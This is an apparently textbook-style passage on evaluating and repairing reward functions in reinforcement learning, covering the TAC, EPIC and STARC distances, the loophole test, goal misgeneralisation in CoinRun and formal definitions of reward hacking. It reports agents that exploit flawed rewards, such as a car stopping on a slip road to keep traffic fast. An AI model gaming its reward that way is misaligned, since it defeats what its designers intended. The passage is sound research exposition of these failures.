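Sanity checks find particular faults, but they don't show which of two imperfect reward functions is better. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) for this purpose. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the designer ranks the same set by expected return under the reward function. The TAC measures how well the two rankings agree, on a scale from -1 to 1.

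### Computing the score

The TAC is the version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P and Q are the numbers of pairs on which the two rankings agree and disagree, like C and D in the earlier formula. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts those that tie only in the person's ranking.

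In the car example, the return is 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and -50 for crashing. Adding the earlier gamble, with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, makes four outcomes and therefore six pairs.

| Pair | Stakeholders prefer | Returns | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving, parking | Arriving | 10, 0 | Yes |
| Arriving, gamble | Arriving | 10, 4 | Yes |
| Arriving, crashing | Arriving | 10, -50 | Yes |
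| Parking, gamble | Parking | 0, 4 | No |
| Parking, crashing | Parking | 0, -50 | Yes |
| Gamble, crashing | Gamble | 4, -50 | Yes |

Five pairs agree, one disagrees and there are no ties, so the TAC is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the designer deletes the crash penalty, parking and crashing both return 0 and the gamble returns 9. Four pairs now agree, one disagrees and one ties, which lowers the TAC to $3/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.55.

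The person doesn't have to rank everything, because the formula uses only the pairs they have judged.

### Equal scores, unequal faults

The TAC weights every pair equally, however much is at stake. On the four outcomes above, any crash return between -90 and 0 gives a score of 0.67. At -89, the reward function favours driving even if about one trip in ten ends in a crash, and at -1 it does so even if as many as ten trips in eleven do. A third reward function could keep the crash at -50 but give 11 for staying parked. This also puts one pair in the wrong order and scores 0.67, but the car would be useless rather than dangerous because it would never leave the kerb.

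A perfect score can be misleading too. With a crash return of -91, the gamble falls just below parking and the TAC rises to 1, yet a policy that crashes on almost one trip in ten would still rank above parking. If the stakeholders would tolerate a crash on only one trip in 100,000, the set needs a gamble near that limit, such as one that crashes on one trip in 50,000. The stakeholders would rank this gamble below parking, but the reward function ranks it above, so adding it lowers the score to 0.8. That still looks high, so a designer should also check which pairs the reward function and the stakeholders rank differently.

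### Changes that leave the score alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't affect the TAC. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the two trajectories or gambles in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If the starting distributions differ, some potential function reverses the preference.

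For example, suppose one car stays parked 60 blocks from its destination and has a return of 0, while another starts 5 blocks away, arrives, and has a return of 10. If the potential is minus the number of blocks left, and 0 once the episode ends, shaping adds 60 to the first return and 5 to the second. The totals are 60 and 15, so the parked car now ranks higher.

The proofs cover tasks that never end, where adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the score unchanged. In a task that ends, adding a constant can change the score, as the earlier example of a bonus per step showed.

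### Choosing what to rank

If all the trajectories in the set are similar, the score can miss faults that affect other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a set with clearly different kinds of behaviour, which a designer can get from human demonstrations or partly trained agents. For Hungry-Thirsty, they took trajectories from partly trained Q-learning agents, grouped them by the number of steps on which the agent was fed (fewer than 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or more), and drew four at random from each group.

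To find out whether 12 trajectories are enough, they scored 54 reward functions on samples of various sizes and on a set of 1,200 trajectories. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, and repeated this 50 times for each sample size.

| Trajectories in the sample | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
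| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.828 means that about 91% of pairs of reward functions come out in the same order with 12 trajectories as with 1,200. That is enough to tell a sound reward function from a poor one, but it is less reliable for choosing between two close candidates, especially since some samples of 12 did noticeably worse than average. Using 25 trajectories instead of 12 looks worthwhile if the person has the patience.

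This evidence comes from one small grid world, and the same procedure generated both the samples and the set of 1,200. Behaviour that no partly trained agent produces is missing from both, so the correlation can't show what difference it would have made.

### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the TAC on 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Each participant first saw 12 trajectories, with video clips, in the order a "domain expert" had ranked them. They then made four choices under each of three conditions: seeing only the reward functions, also seeing the TAC of each, and seeing all of this plus a plot of where the two rankings differed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the task metric than agents trained on the other. The researchers averaged results over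 three learning algorithms and many settings, so a lucky run was unlikely to determine which choice was correct.

| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Perceived workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the TAC, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Three participants chose correctly every time without any help. Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best, and two disliked the bare score because it gave too little information.

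The design of the study made a good result likely. The researchers simulated the expert by ranking the 12 trajectories with the task metric, which they also used to decide which choices were correct. The comparison also leaves out the time a real expert would need to rank trajectories. And the correct choices were rather easy to identify with a metric. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function were fed for fewer than two steps per episode on average, while those trained on the better one were fed for about 30 to 52. If a task metric is already written down, a designer can often use it as the reward function. The TAC is more useful when the objective hasn't been written down, but this study didn't test that case.

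The lunar lander study from January 2026 was more realistic because participants tuned the reward weights themselves. Muslimani and colleagues' human expert was one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of landings from video alone. Participants reviewed 15 of these pairs, and 6 of the 11 participants saw the TAC as well as the returns.

Agents trained on the rewards from those 6 landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other 5. Perceived workload was 2.81 with the score and 4.07 without it. The difference in landings has a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.08 on a two-sided test, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

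The individual results show how loosely the score predicted performance.

| TAC of final reward function | Landings on the pad | Did the participant see the TAC? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | No |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |

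Kendall's tau between the first two columns is about 0.51. All the reward functions that scored below 0.6 failed, and the two that scored above 0.75 worked. Scores between those levels were a poor predictor of whether the lander would reach the pad.

The functions that scored 0.62 and 0.68 have similar weights. Both give 10 for a safe landing and -10 for a crash, and both penalise distance from the pad equally. But the one that scored 0.68 also subtracts 0.1 for each step on which an engine fires, while the other has no engine penalty. After 200 such steps, the penalty adds up to 20, which is the whole difference between landing and crashing. This may be why its agents never reached the pad, but the function also penalises tilt more heavily, and nobody has isolated the cause.

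Part of the mismatch arises because the expert also judged pairs in which both landers failed. In those pairs, the expert might prefer a quick crash, which saves fuel, to a long hover before an inevitable crash. Ranking such pairs differently from the expert lowers a reward function's TAC, even if agents trained on it never crash. The environment's standard reward function has a TAC of only 0.62, but agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

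### Learning a reward function from the score

Participants who saw the TAC still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, only slightly less often than the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had an algorithm learn the reward function from the expert's preferences.

Algorithms of this type improve a score by following its slope, and the TAC has none because it changes in jumps. If the car's crash return moves from -50 to -60, the gamble's lead over parking shrinks from 4 to 3, but the score stays at 0.67. *Soft-TAC* replaces the jumps with a smooth curve. For N pairs of trajectories, it is

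$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \tanh\!\Big( \alpha \big( G(\tau_k^{(1)}) - G(\tau_k^{(2)}) \big) \Big),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and -1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1. A pair therefore contributes nearly 1 if the reward function agrees with the person by a wide margin, and nearly -1 if it disagrees by a wide margin. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the TAC, provided there are no ties.

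The usual method for learning from preferences minimises cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing as the reward function more strongly favours the trajectory labelled worse. One mislabelled pair can then strongly counteract the influence of many correct ones on training. With Soft-TAC, the influence of such a pair shrinks to almost zero. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α, random labelling errors don't change the best reward function if each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward function fits all the true preferences. Their experiments used α = 1, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Soft-TAC could also lead training to ignore a correct label about a rare crash if the reward function strongly favours the wrong trajectory in that pair.

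Both methods were tested on a simulated lunar lander, robot arm (Reacher) and hopping robot (Hopper), and on the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return (higher is better) | -23.3 | -30.6 | -3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

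Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy was statistically significant only in the racing game. In the other three tasks, agents did much better with the standard reward function than with either learned one. The racing test was also the simplest learning problem, because the preferences came from lap times and the algorithm had to learn only one weight, on progress along the track.

A separate racing test used 118 preferences about driving style. Agents trained to be aggressive had about 24 collisions per race, compared with about 1 for agents trained to be timid, so the learned rewards produced distinct styles. The aggressive agents did not overtake or finish significantly better than agents trained on the standard reward.

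These experiments add to the doubts about the TAC as a predictor. All 20 reward functions learned for the lunar lander, ten by each method, scored between 0.80 and 0.88, well above the standard function's 0.62, but agents trained on them landed less reliably. In the lap-time test, the two methods' reward functions scored 0.97 and 0.965, although one produced laps seven seconds faster. The timid reward functions learned with Soft-TAC scored about -0.27, so they ranked more of the expert's pairs wrongly than rightly, and yet the agents trained on them drove timidly. (The researchers picked the most timid versions of each agent for evaluation, which would have helped.)

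### Distances from a reference reward function

Other measures compare two reward functions directly, without human rankings. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's is not enough. If one function is ten times the other, the differences are large even though both rank every policy the same way. Two functions can also rank policies in opposite orders with only tiny differences between their rewards, as when one gives 0.001 wherever the other gives -0.001.

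Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, which avoids both problems in two stages. The first puts each reward function R into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and s' is the next situation. Capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s, it lowers the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms similarly cancel changes that depend on s' and changes that are constant.

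The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{EPIC} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

Two reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0, and two with exactly opposite standardised rewards have a distance of 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) and other work call such a measure a *pseudometric* because different functions can be at distance 0.

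EPIC draws s and s' independently, so it can evaluate a reward function on impossible transitions, such as a car jumping across town in a tenth of a second. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function's output may be meaningless on transitions unlike any it was trained on. The paper's alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), follows the same two stages as EPIC but uses a model of the environment to draw states that could come next. The designer needs such a model, and the paper derives no guarantee about how well the resulting policies perform.

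*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats two reward functions as the same whenever they rank all policies identically in a given environment. Besides shaping and scaling, this covers changes that leave every action's expected reward the same. Suppose that pulling out leads to arrival 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time. One reward function gives 10 for arrival and -50 for a crash, and another gives 4 for pulling out, whatever the result. Both have an expected reward of 4, so a STARC metric gives them a distance of 0. If the road gets worse and the car crashes on 20% of trips, the first function's expected reward falls to -2 while the second's stays at 4. A distance measured in one environment may therefore not hold in another.

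The definition gives stronger guarantees about *regret*, which is the return an agent loses, measured by the true reward function, when it optimises a different one. Skalse and colleagues prove that their distances bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret and a large one means that high regret is possible. EPIC has only an upper bound, which covers policies that are optimal under each reward function. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because when the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies do equally well and regret is zero whatever the rewards.

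All three distances require a reference reward function already known to be right, and a designer who had one would use it. The distances are more useful for research on reward learning, where a benchmark supplies the true reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the TAC for the same purpose, comparing learned reward functions with the standard ones in three simulated movement tasks. Its new method scored highest in two tasks, with 0.72 and 0.63, but only 0.60 in the third, where an older method scored 0.88.

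When there is no reference reward function, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several reward functions by different methods and seeing which ones cluster together, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. Such agreement seems like weak support if all the methods learned from the same data, because they could share its errors. Measuring the distance between reward functions could also help a team confirm that a rewritten version of an approved reward function hasn't changed the task.

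### A driving test for agents

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) treat alignment as a yes-or-no question of whether an agent's behaviour matches a person's values. They compare their method to a driving test that a person could give to any agent, with as few questions as possible. For example, an examiner might ask what a car would do when a cyclist wobbles towards its lane, and fail it if the answer is wrong. A good test would use situations in which agents with the wrong values answer incorrectly. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a test with a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

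Exact verification is rarely practical. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) explains that it can require checking the policy in every possible situation, and that driving has far too many to check. Brown and colleagues therefore also offer approximate tests, which they tried in grid worlds and a simple driving simulation.

Someone deciding whether to approve an agent needs a pass or fail, but that result is less useful for tuning because it doesn't show a designer whether the latest change was an improvement. The test also defines alignment only by the best policy, the standard that Muslimani and colleagues consider too narrow.

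### Why agreement on a sample may not survive training

Every score described here that relies on a sample may miss the behaviour that matters most, because training searches for whatever earns the most reward, and the sample may not include it. Skalse and colleagues make this point about testing a learned reward function on held-out data. They argue that good results apply only to data like the test data, and that optimising the reward function leads the agent away from such data.

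For example, suppose a car can produce 10,000 different drives. Each has a different true return, from 10 for the best to -50 for the worst, which ends in a crash. A reward function gives the correct return for every drive except the crash, which it gives 11. Its average error per drive is 61/10,000, or about 0.006. If a person ranked all 10,000 drives, the reward function would misorder only one pair in 5,000 and have a TAC of 0.9996. A random sample of 12 drives would include the crash about once in 800 attempts, so the designer would almost certainly see a perfect score. But an algorithm that can choose any of the drives will choose the crash, leaving the stakeholders with a return 60 lower than the best drive's.

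The guarantee for EPIC contains the same problem as an explicit condition. If $R_A$ is the true reward function, $R_B$ the one the agent optimises, and $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ their best policies, the regret satisfies

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D_{EPIC}(R_A, R_B).$$

$\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K must be large enough that, at every step, neither best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the distribution used to compute the distance. If the best policy under $R_B$ makes a transition that the distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the guarantee does not hold. For example, if the distribution contains no crashes, the distance may not distinguish a crash penalty of 50 from one of 999,990.

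Spreading the distribution evenly over all transitions restores the guarantee but can make it very loose. With 100 situations and five actions, K could be as high as 100² × 5, or 50,000. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out those that can't happen. Sampling what the best policies do gives the tightest guarantee, but finding those policies usually requires training agents, which the measure was meant to avoid.

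A designer using the TAC should keep adding drives to the sample. Drives from partly trained agents are a good start because optimisation has already shaped them. After each full training run, the designer can ask the stakeholders to rank some of the new agent's drives against the old ones, then recalculate the score. In the example above, the first drive from the trained car would be the crash that the original sample missed.

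## When a trained agent behaves badly, is the reward to blame?

Suppose a trained car keeps lapping a city block and never reaches its destination. The reward function may be at fault. If it gives 1 for every block closer and nothing for moving away, laps can earn more than arriving. Or the reward function may be sound, and the algorithm may have failed to find good behaviour. For example, the last street may need a left turn across traffic that the car has never managed, so it keeps turning right and circles the block. Or the car may have learned a different goal from the intended one, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. If every training trip ended at the railway station, driving to the station earned as much as driving to the chosen destination, so a car sent to the hospital may go to the station and circle there.

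Only a faulty reward function needs rewriting. The car that can't turn left needs more practice, a different algorithm or a shaping reward. The car that heads for the station needs training trips to other places. Doubling the reward for arriving wouldn't help the second car, because driving to the station in training would have earned the doubled reward too.

### The loophole test

Knox and colleagues dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. They suggest a way to check whether the function is flawed:

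1. Take a trajectory in which the trained agent misbehaved.
2. Write a second version that leaves out the bad behaviour and changes as little else as possible.
3. Calculate the return of both versions.
4. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

This is the preference test again, except that the trained agent supplies a drive the designer might never have imagined.

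Suppose the car starts 60 blocks from its destination and gets a reward of 1 for every block it moves closer, 0 for every block it moves farther away and 10 for arriving. Each step covers one block, and the episode ends after 220 steps. The trained car drives 20 blocks towards the destination, then laps a city block 50 times until time runs out. Each lap earns 2, so the return is 20 + 100 = 120. Driving straight to the destination would earn 60 + 10 = 70. Circling earns 50 more, so the reward function is at fault. Subtracting 1 for every block the car moves farther away, the remedy described earlier, would cut the return from circling to 20.

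The edit has to be small. Suppose the episode lasts only 100 steps, and the car drives 20 blocks closer and then does 20 laps, for a return of 60. The direct drive returns 70, but this doesn't clear the reward function of blame, because the direct drive not only leaves out the laps but also arrives. A drive with 10 laps that still arrives in time returns 90, so the reward function does encourage laps. The car has also failed to learn the best way to exploit them.

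If luck played a part, the designer should change only the agent's decision and compare expected returns. Take the earlier car with a crash return of -50, which sets off in fog although it crashes on one trip in ten. Its decision was to set off, and the alternative was to stay parked. Setting off has an expected return of 4 and staying parked has 0, so the reward function is at fault. A designer who instead compared the crash with a safe drive would miss this, because the safe drive has the higher return even though the car made the same decision in both.

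It also helps to calculate the returns twice, once with the rewards as written and once with any discounting and clipping the algorithm applies. If the bad behavior earns the higher return only in the second calculation, the designer should change those settings rather than the reward function.

### Reading the two returns

The loophole test covers one trajectory at a time. To see the whole training run, the designer can go back to Knox's plot of the true return and the return on the training reward.

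| Training return | True return | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The training reward favours bad behaviour |
| Low | Low | The algorithm has not learned the task |
| High in training, low in new conditions | High in training, low in new conditions | Goal misgeneralisation if the agent still acts skilfully, lost skill if it doesn't |
| High | High, but stakeholders object | The "true" reward function leaves something out |

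*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the agent's score on the reward function to distinguish a flawed reward function from a wrongly learned goal. An agent exploiting a flawed reward function scores highly on it, while an agent pursuing the wrong goal scores poorly. The designer has to calculate the score under the conditions in which the agent misbehaved, because the two agents look alike in training.

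The reward function may still be at fault when both curves are low. Roy notes that poor reward specification can also make learning inefficient. If the reward is too rare to learn from, adding a separate shaping reward may fix the problem.

The curves can also look healthy for a long time. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) points to experiments in which both returns rose at first, but then the true return collapsed while the training return kept rising. A designer who checks the true return only during short trial runs could miss the collapse, so the plot should cover the entire final run.

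### Repeating the run

Training the same algorithm on the true reward function, if only in a simulator, is a direct way to tell whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports such a test in a simulator where an agent doses insulin for patients with diabetes. Agents trained on a flawed reward function had a median true return of about -599,000, while agents trained on the true reward function reached -43,400. The algorithm could therefore learn the task, and the flawed reward was to blame.

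Another option is to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Suppose three runs out of ten produce a car that circles. If those three have lower training returns than the rest, they probably got stuck, and more exploration may help. If they have higher returns, the other seven haven't found the loophole yet.

The same reasoning applies to a change of algorithm. If the new algorithm earns a higher training return and the circling stops, the old algorithm was the problem. If the training return rises and the behaviour gets worse, the designer should suspect the reward function. The designer can't identify the cause from behaviour alone, because Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of reward functions under one algorithm barely predicts their ranking under another.

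### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

A reward function can therefore seem sound until a more capable agent optimises it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine deliberately flawed reward functions in four simulated tasks: motorway traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some functions weighted the right outcomes wrongly, some measured a different quantity from the one intended, and one measured the right kind of quantity in only part of the environment. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

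The true return fell with five of the nine reward functions. With four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, a drop that Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic task, the aim was a short average commute but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there, so the many cars on the motorway kept their speed but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

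Strengthening an agent in ways other than increasing its size could also lower the true return. In Riverraid, the proxy and true returns rose together at first, but the true return fell with longer training. Finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the true return in the traffic task, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the COVID-19 task.

The other four reward functions caused no such drop. One of them rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. The researchers deliberately made the functions flawed, so the drop in five out of nine cases doesn't show how often ordinary reward functions fail.

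In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were clearly positively correlated over 30 trajectories, but agents still exploited the flaw. Agents did not exploit it when the correlation was very high. This supports the earlier warning about scores based on a sample, since moderate agreement is weak evidence that agents won't exploit a reward function during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues later returned to the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. In all three, agents trained on a flawed reward function did far worse than a simple starting policy, which confirms the basic failure. They compared prevention methods rather than agents of different sizes, so their results don't test the claim about stronger agents. The insulin task also shows that designers must decide whose wants count before they can call a reward flawed. Pan and colleagues had taken the cost of treatment as the true objective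 and blamed a reward based on health for using too much insulin, while Laidlaw and colleagues took health as the true objective and blamed a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true return by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

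### Goals that coincide in training

The useful experiment for goal misgeneralisation is to separate things that always went together in training. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

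The reward function had no loophole, because a run earned 10 if the agent collected the coin and 0 if it didn't. But during training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Success rates can hide this failure, since an agent running past will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent that got it 55.5% of the time. A designer who saw only the standard agent's 59% success rate might think it had partly learned the task. Its small advantage over the baseline may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

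More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But no fixed amount of variety is sure to be enough. An agent trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

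The designer also has to guess which features to separate. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Neither object matched the training goal, so only the designer could say which choice was right. In a third game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, which each required a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys later outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

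Looking inside the agent may not reveal its goal either. The CoinRun agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The reward estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

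To separate a wrong goal from lost skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's trajectories τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function, and the other is that it was following a rule with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low in the new environment and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of the trajectory under each explanation. In a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of a goal to an agent that went to where the goal used to be, and 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for anything as complex as driving, as the researchers acknowledge. A designer can still ask the same question informally: did the car drive well to the wrong place, or did it just drive badly?

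### Can a designer rule out reward hacking?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call two reward functions *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π' for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the functions are unhackable, and improving a policy by one measure can never make it worse by the other.

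An unhackable reward function can leave out part of the task. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward function that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

This works because the robot has only eight choices of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, even those that act at random, a reward function is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward function does, or if it gives every policy the same return and is therefore useless.

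Indifference points help to explain why. Suppose the true return for a crash is -999,990 and the training reward function makes it -50, with 10 for arriving and 0 for parking under both. Both functions rank the three outcomes in the same order. But a gamble between arriving and crashing ties with parking at a 99.999% chance of arriving under the true function, and at 83.3% under the training function. For any gamble between these two indifference points, such as the 90/10 one, the true function favors parking and the training function favors the gamble. Two reward functions can avoid such conflicts only if all their indifference points match. The problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

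By this definition, a designer who wants to rule out hacking across all possible policies needs a perfectly aligned reward function. Without one, Skalse and colleagues conclude, the designer must limit the available policies or how hard the algorithm optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting optimisation. Skalse and colleagues also advise validating any policy trained on a learned reward function before deploying it.

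They admit that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only conflict involves excellent behaviour that the training reward undervalues and no agent would find by chance. An agent trained on a hackable reward may also never hack it. Nearly every practical reward function is hackable in this sense, so the label can't help a designer choose between two of them.

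Laidlaw and colleagues offer a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes as less strict. It starts from a *base policy* $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a reasonable proxy if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the true rewards in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

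$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Requiring a positive correlation excludes reward functions that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy also provides a clear threshold for failure, but that threshold may be low. If the base policy crashes on one trip in ten, a car that crashes on one in eleven may not count as hacking the reward, even though it is too dangerous to ride in.

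This weaker kind of hacking is possible to rule out. Let $g_{\text{proxy}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ be the trained policy's gains over the base policy in average reward per step, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$g_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big( g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2} \Big).$$

χ² measures how far the trained policy strays from what the base policy does. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often it occurs under the trained policy divided by how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over everything the trained policy does, minus 1. If the proxy gain is 1 and r = 0.9, the true return is certain not to fall as long as the average ratio is below about 6.3. With r = 0.5, the limit is about 2.3. The guarantee disappears if the car does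 something the base policy never does.

The researchers turned this into a penalty for straying from the base policy. The table gives the median true return over five runs.

| Task | Base policy | Flawed reward | Flawed reward with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | -2,280 | -57,380 | -1,150 | -930 |
| Pandemic | -12.3 | -29.6 | -11.2 | -2.7 |
| Insulin | -72,600 | -599,000 | -47,600 | -43,400 |
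| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks, but in the pandemic task it recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward function achieved. A simpler penalty, which compares only the actions the two policies choose in each situation, failed to improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Slightly smaller doses of insulin look harmless individually, but together they can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

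These results also come from the best of several penalty strengths, chosen by true return. A designer who can't measure the true return would have to set the strength from an estimate of r, for example by asking stakeholders to score a sample of human drives. That sample would contain very few crashes, so the estimate could be high even if the reward function penalizes crashes far too little.

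## How can a reward function be corrected from observed bad behaviour?

Changing the reward function repeatedly can easily turn back into trial and error. The designer should therefore change the true reward function only when the behaviour shows that it measures outcomes wrongly. The circling car shows this if the loophole test finds that it earns more by circling than by arriving, so its reward function has to change. The failure of the other car to ever manage a left turn doesn't show such an error.

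A justified change can still break something else, so the designer should rerun every earlier check afterwards. For example, a car that gets 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and -999,990 for crashing accepts about one crash in 100,000 trips. Passengers complain about hard braking, so the designer subtracts 1 for every hard stop. On a route with five hard stops, a successful trip now returns 5, so the car accepts only about one crash in 200,000 trips. On a route with 12 hard stops, arriving returns -2, so the car will stay parked.

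The designer also needs to test the new reward function in environments not used to tune it. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, note that a change often corrects the behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe the usual practice: the designer writes a reward function for a few environments, finds another where it fails, adds that one to the set, and writes a new function that works in all of them. Keeping the old environments protects earlier repairs, but only new ones can reveal reward overfitting. Once a failure in a new environment has led to a revision, that environment becomes part of the tuning set, and the designer needs another for testing.

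### Learning a correction from preferences

A designer may see that a drive is bad without knowing which rewards are responsible. *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, searches for the error automatically. It keeps the designer's function and adds a learned correction g to the reward for each transition:

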